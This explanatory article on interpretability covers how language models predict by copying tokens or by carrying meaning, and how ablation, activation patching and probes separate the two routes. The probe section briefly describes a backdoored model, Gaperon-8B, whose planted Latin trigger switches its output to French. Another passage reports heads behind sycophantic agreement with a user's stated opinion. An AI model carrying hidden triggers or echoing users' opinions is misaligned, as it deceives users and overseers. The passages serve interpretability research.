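# Surface-token and semantic routes in language model predictions, and how to measure their balance

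## Two routes to a prediction and the interventions that separate them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It can often reach the same prediction either by matching and copying exact strings in the text or by working from what the words mean. The output rarely shows which route produced it. Researchers have therefore built prompts on which the two routes give different results, and methods for switching off parts of the network or replacing what those parts compute.

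Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, used vocabulary lists to separate the two routes. One prompt lists ten numbered English words, from "live" to "recover", then repeats the list but stops after the number 10. A model can supply "recover" either by copying the string from the first list or by carrying over the word's meaning and expressing it in English again. A nonsense version of the prompt replaces the words with fragments such as "any insp" and "ercase". These have no meaning to carry over, so only exact copying can complete the list. In a French version, the first list ends with "saumons" and the second gives English translations. The answer, "salmon", appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying strings will not produce it.

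### From tokens to logits

Before a text enters the model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often pieces of words. "Waxwing", an example from Feucht and colleagues, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector being revised at each token position is called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon-8B, in which each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

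*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds its output to. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. One part of a head determines which positions it draws on, and another part determines what it copies from them. Token induction heads are the best-known example. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on each position separately.

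After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. For example, a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely, because e³ is about 20. Many experiments therefore track the logit difference, which is one candidate token's logit minus another's.

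Components add their outputs to a shared sum, so an experimenter can remove or replace one contribution and let the later layers run as usual. All the interventions below rely on this.

### What a route carries and where it comes from

The surface route is computation that predicts from the identity or position of tokens, without using their meaning. The semantic route predicts from a representation of meaning, which the model could also express in other tokens, such as a synonym or a translation. For example, the surface route handles "waxwing" as three tokens, one after another, while the semantic route represents the bird as a single concept. Both routes can contribute to the same prediction, which is why we speak of a balance between them.

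Feucht and colleagues borrowed the idea from the psychology of reading. Psychologists describe one route that converts letters into sounds and another that leads directly to the meaning of a whole word. In 1966 Marshall and Newcombe reported on a patient who, after a brain injury, read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school", errors that kept the general meaning of each word but not its spelling.

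It is easy to confuse this distinction with another one, between information in the prompt and information that training has stored in the model's weights, the numbers that define the network. The two distinctions cross, and each combination has plausible examples:

| | From the prompt | From the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Token identity** | Copying "ercase" from a nonsense list | Completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" as a fixed phrase |
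| **Meaning** | Carrying over the sense of "saumons" from a French list | Completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" |

A surface route need not copy anything from earlier in the prompt. Bigram predictions, for example, guess the next token from the current token alone. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched models of up to about one billion parameters for small sets of weights that still make these predictions when the other tested weights are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back) were enough to track bigram statistics with a correlation of 0.96. Most of these weights are in feed-forward layers, which process each position without access to earlier ones.

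Showing that an answer came from the prompt does not show which route the model used. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, replaced "Seattle" with "New York" in a passage about the Space Needle, so that a model answering "New York" must have taken it from the passage. In three models of up to eight billion parameters, such answers depended on about ten attention heads. Answers from the weights depended on more than thirty heads, with little overlap between the two sets, and relied more on feed-forward layers. These results distinguish answers taken from the passage from those stored in the weights, but the model could have processed "New York" either as a string or as a representation of the city.

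Translation draws on both the prompt, which supplies the meaning of "saumons", and the weights, which supply the English spelling. A correct translation is good evidence for the semantic route but not proof of it, because a model that had merely stored "saumons" and "salmon" as a pair of strings could give the right answer without representing what they mean.

### Ablation: removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model then gets wrong. This tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Variants of ablation differ in what they replace that contribution with.

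Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, object that zero has no special meaning for a component. A head may add much the same vector on every text, and later layers may rely on it. Zero ablation removes this constant part along with any information the head carried from the prompt. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average over other text. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, this keeps the average and removes only the variation around it. Feucht and colleagues averaged over 1,024 random documents. This suits questions about routes, because a head's average over unrelated documents contains no information about the tenth word of a particular list. Resampling ablation uses the component's output from a run on a different prompt, so later layers receive a vector that the component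 really produces, but with the wrong content.

Removing almost any component does some harm, whatever its function. Li and Subramani therefore compare each ablation with a control that removes a random set of components of the same size and the same mix of heads and feed-forward layers. They count only the additional drop in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 70% after the random removal and 30% after removal of the set under study. The set's necessity score is (70 − 30) / 80, or 0.5.

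Even a high score is weak evidence of what the components do. In five models of two to four billion parameters, Li and Subramani selected the most important heads and feed-forward layers for each of six tasks. Removing a task's own set hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's set. With a different selection method, the gap was 5.4 points. So a drop in translation performance after ablation is weak evidence for a semantic route. The same ablation should also leave the copying of nonsense intact, and ablating the supposed surface heads should impair that copying but not translation.

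### Activation patching: replacing a component's output

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from a run on another prompt. It needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, an altered version that does not. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome", and "The Louvre is in" leads to "Paris".

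Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the model predicts "Rome" again, the activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which is resampling ablation with a deliberately chosen second prompt, copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the model no longer predicts "Rome", the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

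To express how much a denoising patch restores, Kulumba and many others compare three logit differences (LD):

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference between the right word and a wrong one is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt. Patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1. This closes 2 points of the 4-point gap between the two prompts, so the patch recovers half of the behaviour.

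Noising the same head might lower the clean score only from 3 to 2, a loss of a quarter. Both figures can be correct. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions measure different quantities and that the gap between them is an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on what other components are doing.

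Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the practical consequence. If a behaviour needs two components together (an AND), noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough (an OR), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one changes nothing. The English vocabulary list has the OR form wherever both routes work, so a researcher who noised only one route at a time would find no effect from either and might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

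The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, since patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" will locate components that deal with the person but miss those that make the answer a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country. Replacing "recover" with "window" in the vocabulary list changes both the string and the meaning, so a head that restores the answer could belong to either route. To separate the routes, the two prompts must differ in either the string or the meaning, but not both.

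Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures, and Zhang and Nanda (2023) also recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started, and accuracy doesn't change unless the top answer does. But the logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer. In the invented case, a patch that damaged the model until both candidates were level would move the score from −1 to 0. That would count as a 25% recovery, even though the patch carried no information about the right word. Looking at each logit separately reveals this problem.

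"Sufficient" also has a narrow sense here. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats recovery as the effect of a replacement within the full model. Because the rest of the network is still running, recovery does not prove that the patched heads would be enough by themselves. Chang and Bergen's test is stricter because it zeroes the other weights.

All of these interventions require access to a model's internals. Most published experiments use open models with up to about ten billion parameters, and their numerical results may not hold for much larger models.

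### Why outputs, attention patterns and probes are not enough

Reading a model's answers takes less work than intervening on it, but the answers alone may not show which route produced them. When Feucht and colleagues ablated either the heads that copy tokens or the heads that copy word meanings, Llama-2-7b still copied English accurately, because either route could produce the correct word. Conflicting prompts solve only part of this problem. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) gave four models short Python functions whose names or comments contradicted the code. An answer that fits the comment shows that the model followed the comment rather than the code, but not how it represented the conflict or where it resolved it, so the researchers patched in both directions between prompts that matched token for token.

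Attention patterns show how strongly a head attends to each earlier position. They can suggest which route a head supports, because heads that copy tokens tend to attend to the next token to be copied, while heads that copy meanings tend to attend to the last token of the next word. These positions are the same when the next word is a single token. The patterns also don't show what the head copies from a position or whether later layers use it. Basu and colleagues found heads that attended strongly to the answer in a passage even when the model was answering from knowledge stored in its weights.

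Probes are small classifiers or regressions that researchers train to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream (correlation 0.67), yet removing the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one point. The models may still use the depth signal, since further interventions suggested that it helps direct attention, but the probe could not have shown which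 pathway the answers depended on.

The gap appears in larger models too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's activations into thousands of features. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for their influence on the output reversed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Similarly, the identity and the meaning of "recover" in a vocabulary list may both be readable from the residual stream, even if the prediction uses only one of them.

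Probes can also miss a signal that affects the output. Gaperon-8B contains a planted trigger, three Latin words that switch its output from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary French and English text to detect the language at each layer. The probe classified the triggered text as English through much of the second half of the network, yet corrupting the final token position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French.

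## Repeating random tokens: how exact copying works

The surface route is easiest to study with a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. A model can only guess the tokens in the first copy, but it can predict each token in the second by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating whatever came next. Grammar, topic and factual knowledge don't help. Even when a random token is a whole word, its meaning gives no clue to the next token.

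Random tokens also rule out a cruder kind of copying. In ordinary text, a head could attend from "Nobel" to an earlier "Prize" because the two often appear together in the training data, even if "Prize" followed a different word in this text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used random strings to exclude such heads, and left out the most and least common tokens. Feucht and colleagues instead shuffled the tokens of real documents, to avoid tokens so rare in the training data that they might distort the results.

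### The induction circuit, step by step

Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism behind this copying in 2021, in small models with attention layers but no feed-forward layers. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Feucht and colleagues illustrate it with the word "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". In their example, the word has appeared once, other text has followed, and the current token is again "w".

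An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the head converts these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Each position also has a value vector, which holds what the head will copy from there. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, adds the results together, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and writes the output to the residual stream.

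The first head in the circuit is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the token before and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The stream at "ax" then contains both "ax" and a record that "w" came before it.

| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head | Match with the current token, "w" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ax | preceded by "w" | yes |
| 3 | wing | preceded by "ax" | no |

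The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at the final "w" encodes "w", while its keys encode the preceding tokens that the first head recorded. The query therefore matches the key at "ax", and the head attends there. The value there encodes "ax" itself, so the head's output raises the logit of "ax". If the model then produces "ax", that becomes the current token, and the same steps raise the logit of "wing". The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens these are.

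Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, studied this circuit in a model with 127 million parameters. On repeated random tokens, one of its induction heads placed 70% of its attention on the correct token. Removing the model's two previous-token heads reduced that share to 1%.

The previous-token heads in turn depend on a vector that the first feed-forward layer adds, almost unchanged, at every position. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys by an angle that increases with position. When a query and a key both come from the same constant vector, their score depends only on the distance between them, and in these heads the score is highest at a distance of one token. Replacing the feed-forward layer's output with zeros (zero ablation) cut one head's attention to the previous token from 99% to 3%. Replacing the output with its mean (mean ablation),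 which preserves the constant vector, left that attention intact. A researcher who used only zero ablation could have wrongly concluded that the head needed information about particular tokens.

Fittschen and colleagues then wrote the circuit by hand into a network with random weights, designing its induction heads to match on token identity alone. Before any training, these heads placed 74% to 81% of their attention on the correct token. This is strong evidence that exact copying requires no representation of meaning. Other models may copy differently, since the design was based on measurements from one small model. Olsson and colleagues report signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head retrieves the position of the previous "w" and the induction head attends to the next position.

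### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the key at "ax" can reflect only "ax" and its position. The induction head needs a key that also reflects the preceding token, "w", so a head in an earlier layer must first copy information about "w" to the position of "ax".

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

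mixed key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Training determines a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads, and they did not show the sudden improvement in using earlier text that deeper models showed early in training. One-layer models with mixed keys showed this improvement.

Mathematical results support the same conclusion, except for very large one-layer models. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can do the task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the bound in terms of text length, saying that a single layer cannot do the task if its size grows more slowly than the length of the text. Training produces the two-layer arrangement without researchers building it in. In the small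 model of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

### Scores for matching and copying

In large models, researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends to the right place. For a string of N tokens shown twice, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define it as:

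prefix-matching score = (1/N) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. With N = 50, the second copy starts at position 51, which repeats the token at position 1. The formula takes the attention from position 51 to position 2, which holds the token that followed the first occurrence, and does the same for the rest of the second copy. A score of 0.7 means the head places 70% of its attention on the correct tokens, on average. String lengths range from 25 tokens in Olsson and colleagues' work to 1,000 in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026).

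The score does not require text tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech tokens, on random strings of each kind. The high-scoring heads were distributed similarly across the model in both cases, although their scores varied.

The copying score measures how much a head promotes the token it attends to, relative to the other tokens in the string. Olsson and colleagues multiply the head's output by the matrix that normally converts the final residual stream into logits. This shows which tokens the head would promote if no later layer changed its output. They subtract the average logit, set negative values to zero, and calculate the attended token's share of the remaining increase across the tokens in the string. They rescale this share so that 1 means the head promotes only the attended token and −1 means it promotes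 only the others.

Neither score shows whether the whole model copies correctly, so Aoyama and colleagues measure how often the model's top prediction in the second copy is the right token.

### Heads that match but do not copy

Separate weights control where a head attends and what it writes, so a head can match prefixes without copying. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On parallel sentences in English, French and German, it attended to the words to be translated next. They suspected that later layers had to process its output further, which a score based on the direct effect on logits would not measure. Some of their larger models also contained a few heads that matched prefixes but had negative copying scores.

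Recent models commonly have such heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head only if it ranks in the top 5% of its model on both the matching and copying scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 51 of the 1,024 heads pass each threshold, but only seven pass both. In Mistral-7B, 15 of 1,024 heads pass both, as do five of 672 in Gemma-2-9B. These cut-offs are relative, so a head just below one may still copy to some degree. If the two scores were unrelated, only two or three heads in the Llama model would pass both by chance, so matching and copying tend to go together.

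The same work found that some heads that match without copying carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, where it can sway the model's answer. Of the top 20 such opinion heads in Mistral-7B, five passed the prefix-matching threshold, but none passed the copying threshold. Patching the output of opinion heads into a run on an unrelated question raised the probability of the original answer much less than patching the output of heads that retrieve answers. The opinion heads seem to point to an answer in the prompt, which later heads then look up.

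Researchers disagree about whether to use both scores. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for prefix matching alone, because earlier work found that nearly all heads have some copying ability, so the copying score does not distinguish induction heads well. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a measure based only on attention was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction than one that included what the head writes. Prefix matching may be enough to find candidate heads, but attributing a prediction to exact copying also requires evidence that the head promotes the token it attends to.

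### From small models to large ones

The early evidence was strongest for the simplest models. Elhage and colleagues used the weights of a two-layer model to work out how one of its induction heads operated. Olsson and colleagues extended the study to 34 models and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. They considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, where heads can also act through those layers.

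Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence from those models was largely correlational. Induction heads appeared in the same short period of training in which the models became much better at using earlier text. The broader proposal that induction heads drive most in-context learning therefore had much weaker support in large models than in small ones. Feucht and colleagues later provided causal evidence about exact copying itself by showing that ablating token induction heads disrupted the copying of nonsense in models with seven to eight billion parameters.

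The ablations of small models had a limitation too, because Olsson and colleagues held every attention pattern at its original value while they removed a head. Removing a previous-token head therefore did not change where the induction heads attended, even though the circuit depends on that previous-token head.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The two studies define induction heads differently. Elhage and colleagues define them mechanistically, as heads that use information from a previous-token head to find a match and then copy the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues could not trace the weights of large models in the same way, so they switched to a behavioural definition: an induction head is any head that shows both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens.

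*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a former researcher at Redwood Research, warns against using the first definition to explain heads found with the second. We cannot tell from a high score how a head in a large model finds its match, and we can tell little about what the head does in ordinary text. The essay suggests that some heads normally do more complicated processing and fall back on exact copying when the tokens are random and there is nothing else to use.

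In GPT-2 small, for example, researchers had found that some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the correct name to the output when the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Two heads of each kind rank in the top 10% on both scores, so the scores alone would not distinguish their roles. Olsson and colleagues also describe a head that scored 0.94 for matching and 0.69 for copying and could follow an abstract pattern. Their prompt used the label 0 for a month followed by an animal, as in "April frog" and "June lion". When the model had to label a new pair, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the same category, even when the words differed.

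A token induction head identified on random strings can also contribute to the semantic route in other prompts. Its score on those strings shows that it can copy exactly, but not that it is doing so in a particular prediction.

### When a token has had several successors

The simple circuit doesn't determine a single prediction if different tokens have followed the current token earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. As induction heads formed during training, the model became worse at predicting this first "Potter" because it now predicted "Dursley" again.

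One solution is for the head to attend equally to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If "w" has been followed by "ax" three times and by "ick" once, "ax" gets three quarters of the attention, so the head effectively counts which tokens have followed "w" in the text. Saanum and Schulz (2025) found in *Not all induction heads are created equal* that heads within a single layer can divide their attention differently. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mainly to the latest repetition, another mainly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also spread its attention over the surrounding tokens.

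A head can also narrow the choice by matching more than one token. Suppose a text contains "k w ax" and later "m w ick", and now ends in "m w". Matching "w" alone leaves both "ax" and "ick" as candidates, while matching "m w" selects "ick". This requires each key to carry information about the two preceding tokens, and the query to include both the current token and the one before it.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much longer matches contribute in two-layer models, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced the induction head's attention with a rule that attends to the first token of the text and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost when he ablated the head. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

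The longest match a model can represent depends on its design. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under a technical assumption, that two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers cannot match four or more preceding tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer model with feed-forward layers can match any fixed number.

Saanum and Schulz also found that the wider context affected where heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attended. When they scrambled the third repetition of the phrase, two heads almost stopped attending to it. They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each one three times in mixed order, so that the same tokens had different successors in different versions. One head at first attended to successors from all the versions. After three repetitions, it attended mainly to those from the current version.

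The researchers interpret this change as a form of learning within the prompt. Matching several tokens could explain much of the head's preference for the right version, but it less easily explains why the preference took time to appear. Either way, the versions differed only in token order, so a head could distinguish them without using meaning. The study examined attention patterns and did not ablate the heads, so it does not show how much their attention affected the model's predictions.

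## Copying words and copying nonsense: the dual-route experiments

A model can copy random tokens only token by token, but it can also copy ordinary words by their meaning. Feucht and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind each way of copying in four open models of about seven to eight billion parameters (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). They call the heads that copy meanings "concept induction heads". They use "concept" to mean a word or name, often several tokens long, such as "waxwing" or "Paul Chambers".

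### Two routes in human reading

Psychologists distinguish a "sublexical" reading route, which converts letters into sounds, from a "lexical" route, which recognises whole words. The brain-imaging study *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading* gives an example of a string that each route fails to read. The lexical route cannot retrieve "sploice" because it is not a word, and the sublexical route mispronounces "yacht" because its spelling is irregular. Nonsense copying and translation play similar roles in the model experiments.

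*Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia* (Marshall and Newcombe, 1966) describes the patient who read CANARY as "parrot", identified by the initials G.R. He had accidentally shot himself in the head in 1944. Two decades later he could read 45% of 465 sampled nouns but only 6% of 284 verbs. When he misread a noun, his answer was related to it in meaning 69% of the time. He also seemed to know when an answer was imprecise. When shown COLLEGE, for example, he replied "school . . . not ordinary".

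This condition is called deep dyslexia, and Feucht and colleagues compare removing a model's token induction heads to giving it the condition. The comparison is loose because, according to *Contribution of the Cognitive Approach to Language Assessment to the Differential Diagnosis*, damage to the sublexical route alone causes phonological dyslexia, while deep dyslexia involves damage to both routes. The symptoms partly match. Davies and Cuetos (2006), in *Acquired Dyslexia in Spanish*, describe a patient with deep dyslexia who could read many words, with some errors of meaning, but no nonwords.

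The other difference is that G.R. could still copy. He reproduced newspaper paragraphs correctly and could rewrite capitals as joined-up handwriting. After copying PUT FIVE SHILLINGS ON A GOOD HORSE, he read it aloud as "Five bob . . . best horse". He made errors when reading aloud, whereas the models make them when copying. The analogy suggested what to look for in a language model, but it is not evidence that a model works this way.

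### Finding heads that carry a whole word

The slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) explain the search with the word "cardinals", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "card" and "inals". The clean prompt is "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", and the next token should be "card". The corrupted prompt replaces the first sentence with unrelated text but still ends in "I hear the". The experimenter takes one head's output at the final "the" in the clean run and patches it into the same position in the corrupted run. If "card" becomes more likely, the head was copying at least the next token.

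To find heads that carry the whole word, the experimenter adds "card" to the end of both prompts. The experimenter still patches at "the", but now measures the probability of "inals", one position later. Both prompts already contain "card", so a head that copied only "card" would add nothing new. If "inals" becomes more likely, the head's output probably contained information about the rest of the word.

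In the actual experiment, Feucht and colleagues surrounded each concept with random tokens instead of an English sentence. The first half of the clean prompt is a random string followed by the concept. The second half repeats the random string and ends with the concept's first token. The corrupted prompt has the same second half but a completely different random first half. Each head h then receives a concept copying score:

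concept copying score of h = average over concepts of [P(c₂ with h patched) − P(c₂ in the corrupted run)]

Here c₂ is the concept's second token, and the concepts are 1,024 subjects from a dataset of factual statements. The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the concept and measures the first of them, r₁, directly after the patched position:

token copying score of h = average over random strings of [P(r₁ with h patched) − P(r₁ in the corrupted run)]

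The random strings matter in the second score because the first token of a real word could come from either kind of head.

A head might also raise c₂ by copying several tokens at once as a list, without representing a word. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each head raised the second token of a random string. Some heads raised it, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real concepts. They consider this preliminary evidence. It doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a head has learned to find the ends of words and copies "inals" from there as a string, which could happen because the second token of a two-token word is also its last. Tests on translation are therefore more informative than the score, because no string from the first list is correct in them.

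The scores are also small. Patching the strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 1 in layer 14 (written 14.1), raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, roughly ten times the score of the next head. The effect is small because everything else in the run, where the word never appeared, also affects the prediction. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't measure how much each head contributes to a normal prediction.

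The two rankings share few top heads. Across all heads, the two scores are negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. The top concept heads are concentrated in the early to middle layers, while the top token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. The method may account for some of this difference, because a patch at "the" can affect the prediction at "card" only if a head in a later layer moves the information across. No head in the final layer could therefore get a concept copying score.

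### Where the two kinds of head attend

At the token "card", the word could still be "cardinals" or "cardboard". The whole word is first visible at its last token, and earlier research had found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word there. A head that copies meanings should therefore attend to the last token of a word, whereas token heads attend to the start.

In a repeated sentence containing "windowpane", which Llama-2-7b splits into "window", "p" and "ane", this is what Feucht and colleagues observed. Just before the second "windowpane", the top token heads attended to "window" and the top concept heads attended to "ane". To measure the pattern across many words, they used two matching scores. Next-token matching is their name for prefix matching on random tokens. Last-token matching measures attention to the end of a concept instead:

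last-token matching score = average of A(last repeated random token, cₘ)

Here cₘ is the last token of a concept of two to five tokens, and A is the adjusted attention from the first position named to the second. To calculate A, Feucht and colleagues multiplied each raw attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. They did this because heads with nothing to copy often put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, where the value vector is short and adds little to the output.

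In Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlated at 0.63 with next-token matching, and the concept copying score correlated at 0.44 with last-token matching. Both correlations were statistically significant in all four models. They are a useful check because each compares a score from patching with a score from attention. But a correlation of 0.44 leaves most of the variation between heads unexplained, so attention to the ends of words is not enough to identify a concept head. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the words themselves. If a model predicts "windowpane" after reading only "window" and "p", it may store some of the meaning at "p", and a concept head may then spread its attention over "p" and the word's last token.

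*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) later examined the induction heads that the dual-route study had identified in Llama-2-7b, using pairs of sentences that listed alternatives joined by "or". The heads attended most strongly to the repeated item when the second pair of alternatives had the same surface form in both sentences. This is consistent with the heads playing their proposed role outside random strings too, but the result again concerns attention rather than the model's answers.

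### What the heads copy

For head h, multiplying the vector at a position by the head's value matrix V and then its output matrix O gives what the head would copy from there. Feucht and colleagues added these products together for the k highest-ranked concept heads:

concept lens = Σ O(h) V(h), over the top k concept heads

Applying this matrix to any vector in the residual stream, and then converting the result to logits, shows roughly what the concept heads would copy from that vector. For the token "inals", the result was words about birds, sport or the Catholic Church, depending on which kind of cardinals the prompt was about. The token was the same each time, so these heads must extract more than its identity.

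Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the same matrix, the concept lens, on word analogies in Llama-2-7b. If vectors represent meaning consistently, Athens − Greece + China should land nearest to Beijing. This arithmetic gave the right word 47% of the time with the model's unmodified vectors and 80% of the time after the vectors were multiplied by the concept lens. A matching "token lens", which sums the weights of the token heads, worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses worked for making nouns plural, but only the token lens worked for verbs, perhaps because a plural verb reflects grammatical agreement more than a change in meaning.

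These results add a different kind of support for the division of labour, since the heads were ranked using copying experiments rather than analogies. They don't show that the two kinds of information occupy completely separate parts of the residual stream. With 80 heads, each lens can draw on all 4,096 dimensions of a vector, although restricting it to the 256 most important directions did no harm. Both lenses also show what the heads can extract, which may not be what a particular prediction uses.

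### Removing each set of heads

To find out which heads the models use, Feucht and colleagues removed the top-ranked heads of each kind by mean ablation at every position in the prompt, then tested the models on vocabulary lists. Besides the English, nonsense and French lists, they used four other foreign languages, synonyms, antonyms, and words to rewrite in capitals or with an initial capital. Each task had 1,024 prompts. A model scored a point if it correctly predicted the first token of the tenth answer. For tasks that change the word, they excluded pairs that start with the same token, so that copying the original could not earn the point.

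In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

| Task | Example | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense copying | "ercase" → "ercase" | Fails | Little change |
| Translation | "chiens" → "dogs" | Little change | Large drop |
| Synonyms and antonyms | "messy" → "neat" | Little change | Large drop |
| Capitalisation | "recover" → "RECOVER" | Little change | Little change |
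| English copying | "recover" → "recover" | Little change | Little change |

The first two rows matter most because they show opposite patterns. Removing the concept heads damaged translation and spared nonsense copying, while removing the token heads did the reverse. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, though nonsense copying might have failed just because it was more fragile if Feucht and colleagues had removed only the token heads. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it for the same reason when they compare patients. It also answers the objection from Li and Subramani's work that removing the heads for one task often harms another about as much. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest when about 80 concept heads were removed, out of 1,024 heads in the model.

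A drop in translation performance could still come from losing either the meaning of the word or information about the task. Function vector heads supply information about which task the examples in a prompt show. In both Llama models, the top-ranked concept head is also the top-ranked function vector head, and removing function vector heads damages translation too. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two roles by patching heads between translation prompts. Patching concept heads mainly changed which word the model produced, while patching function vector heads could change the language of the word.

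English copying survives the loss of either set of heads, which fits the OR arrangement in which removing one component at a time reveals nothing. Feucht and colleagues do not report removing both sets together, so the case for two sufficient routes rests on the other tasks. Ablating the token heads stops nonsense copying, so the English answers that survive this ablation probably don't come from ordinary token copying. Ablating the concept heads stops translation, so the English answers that survive that ablation probably don't need meaning.

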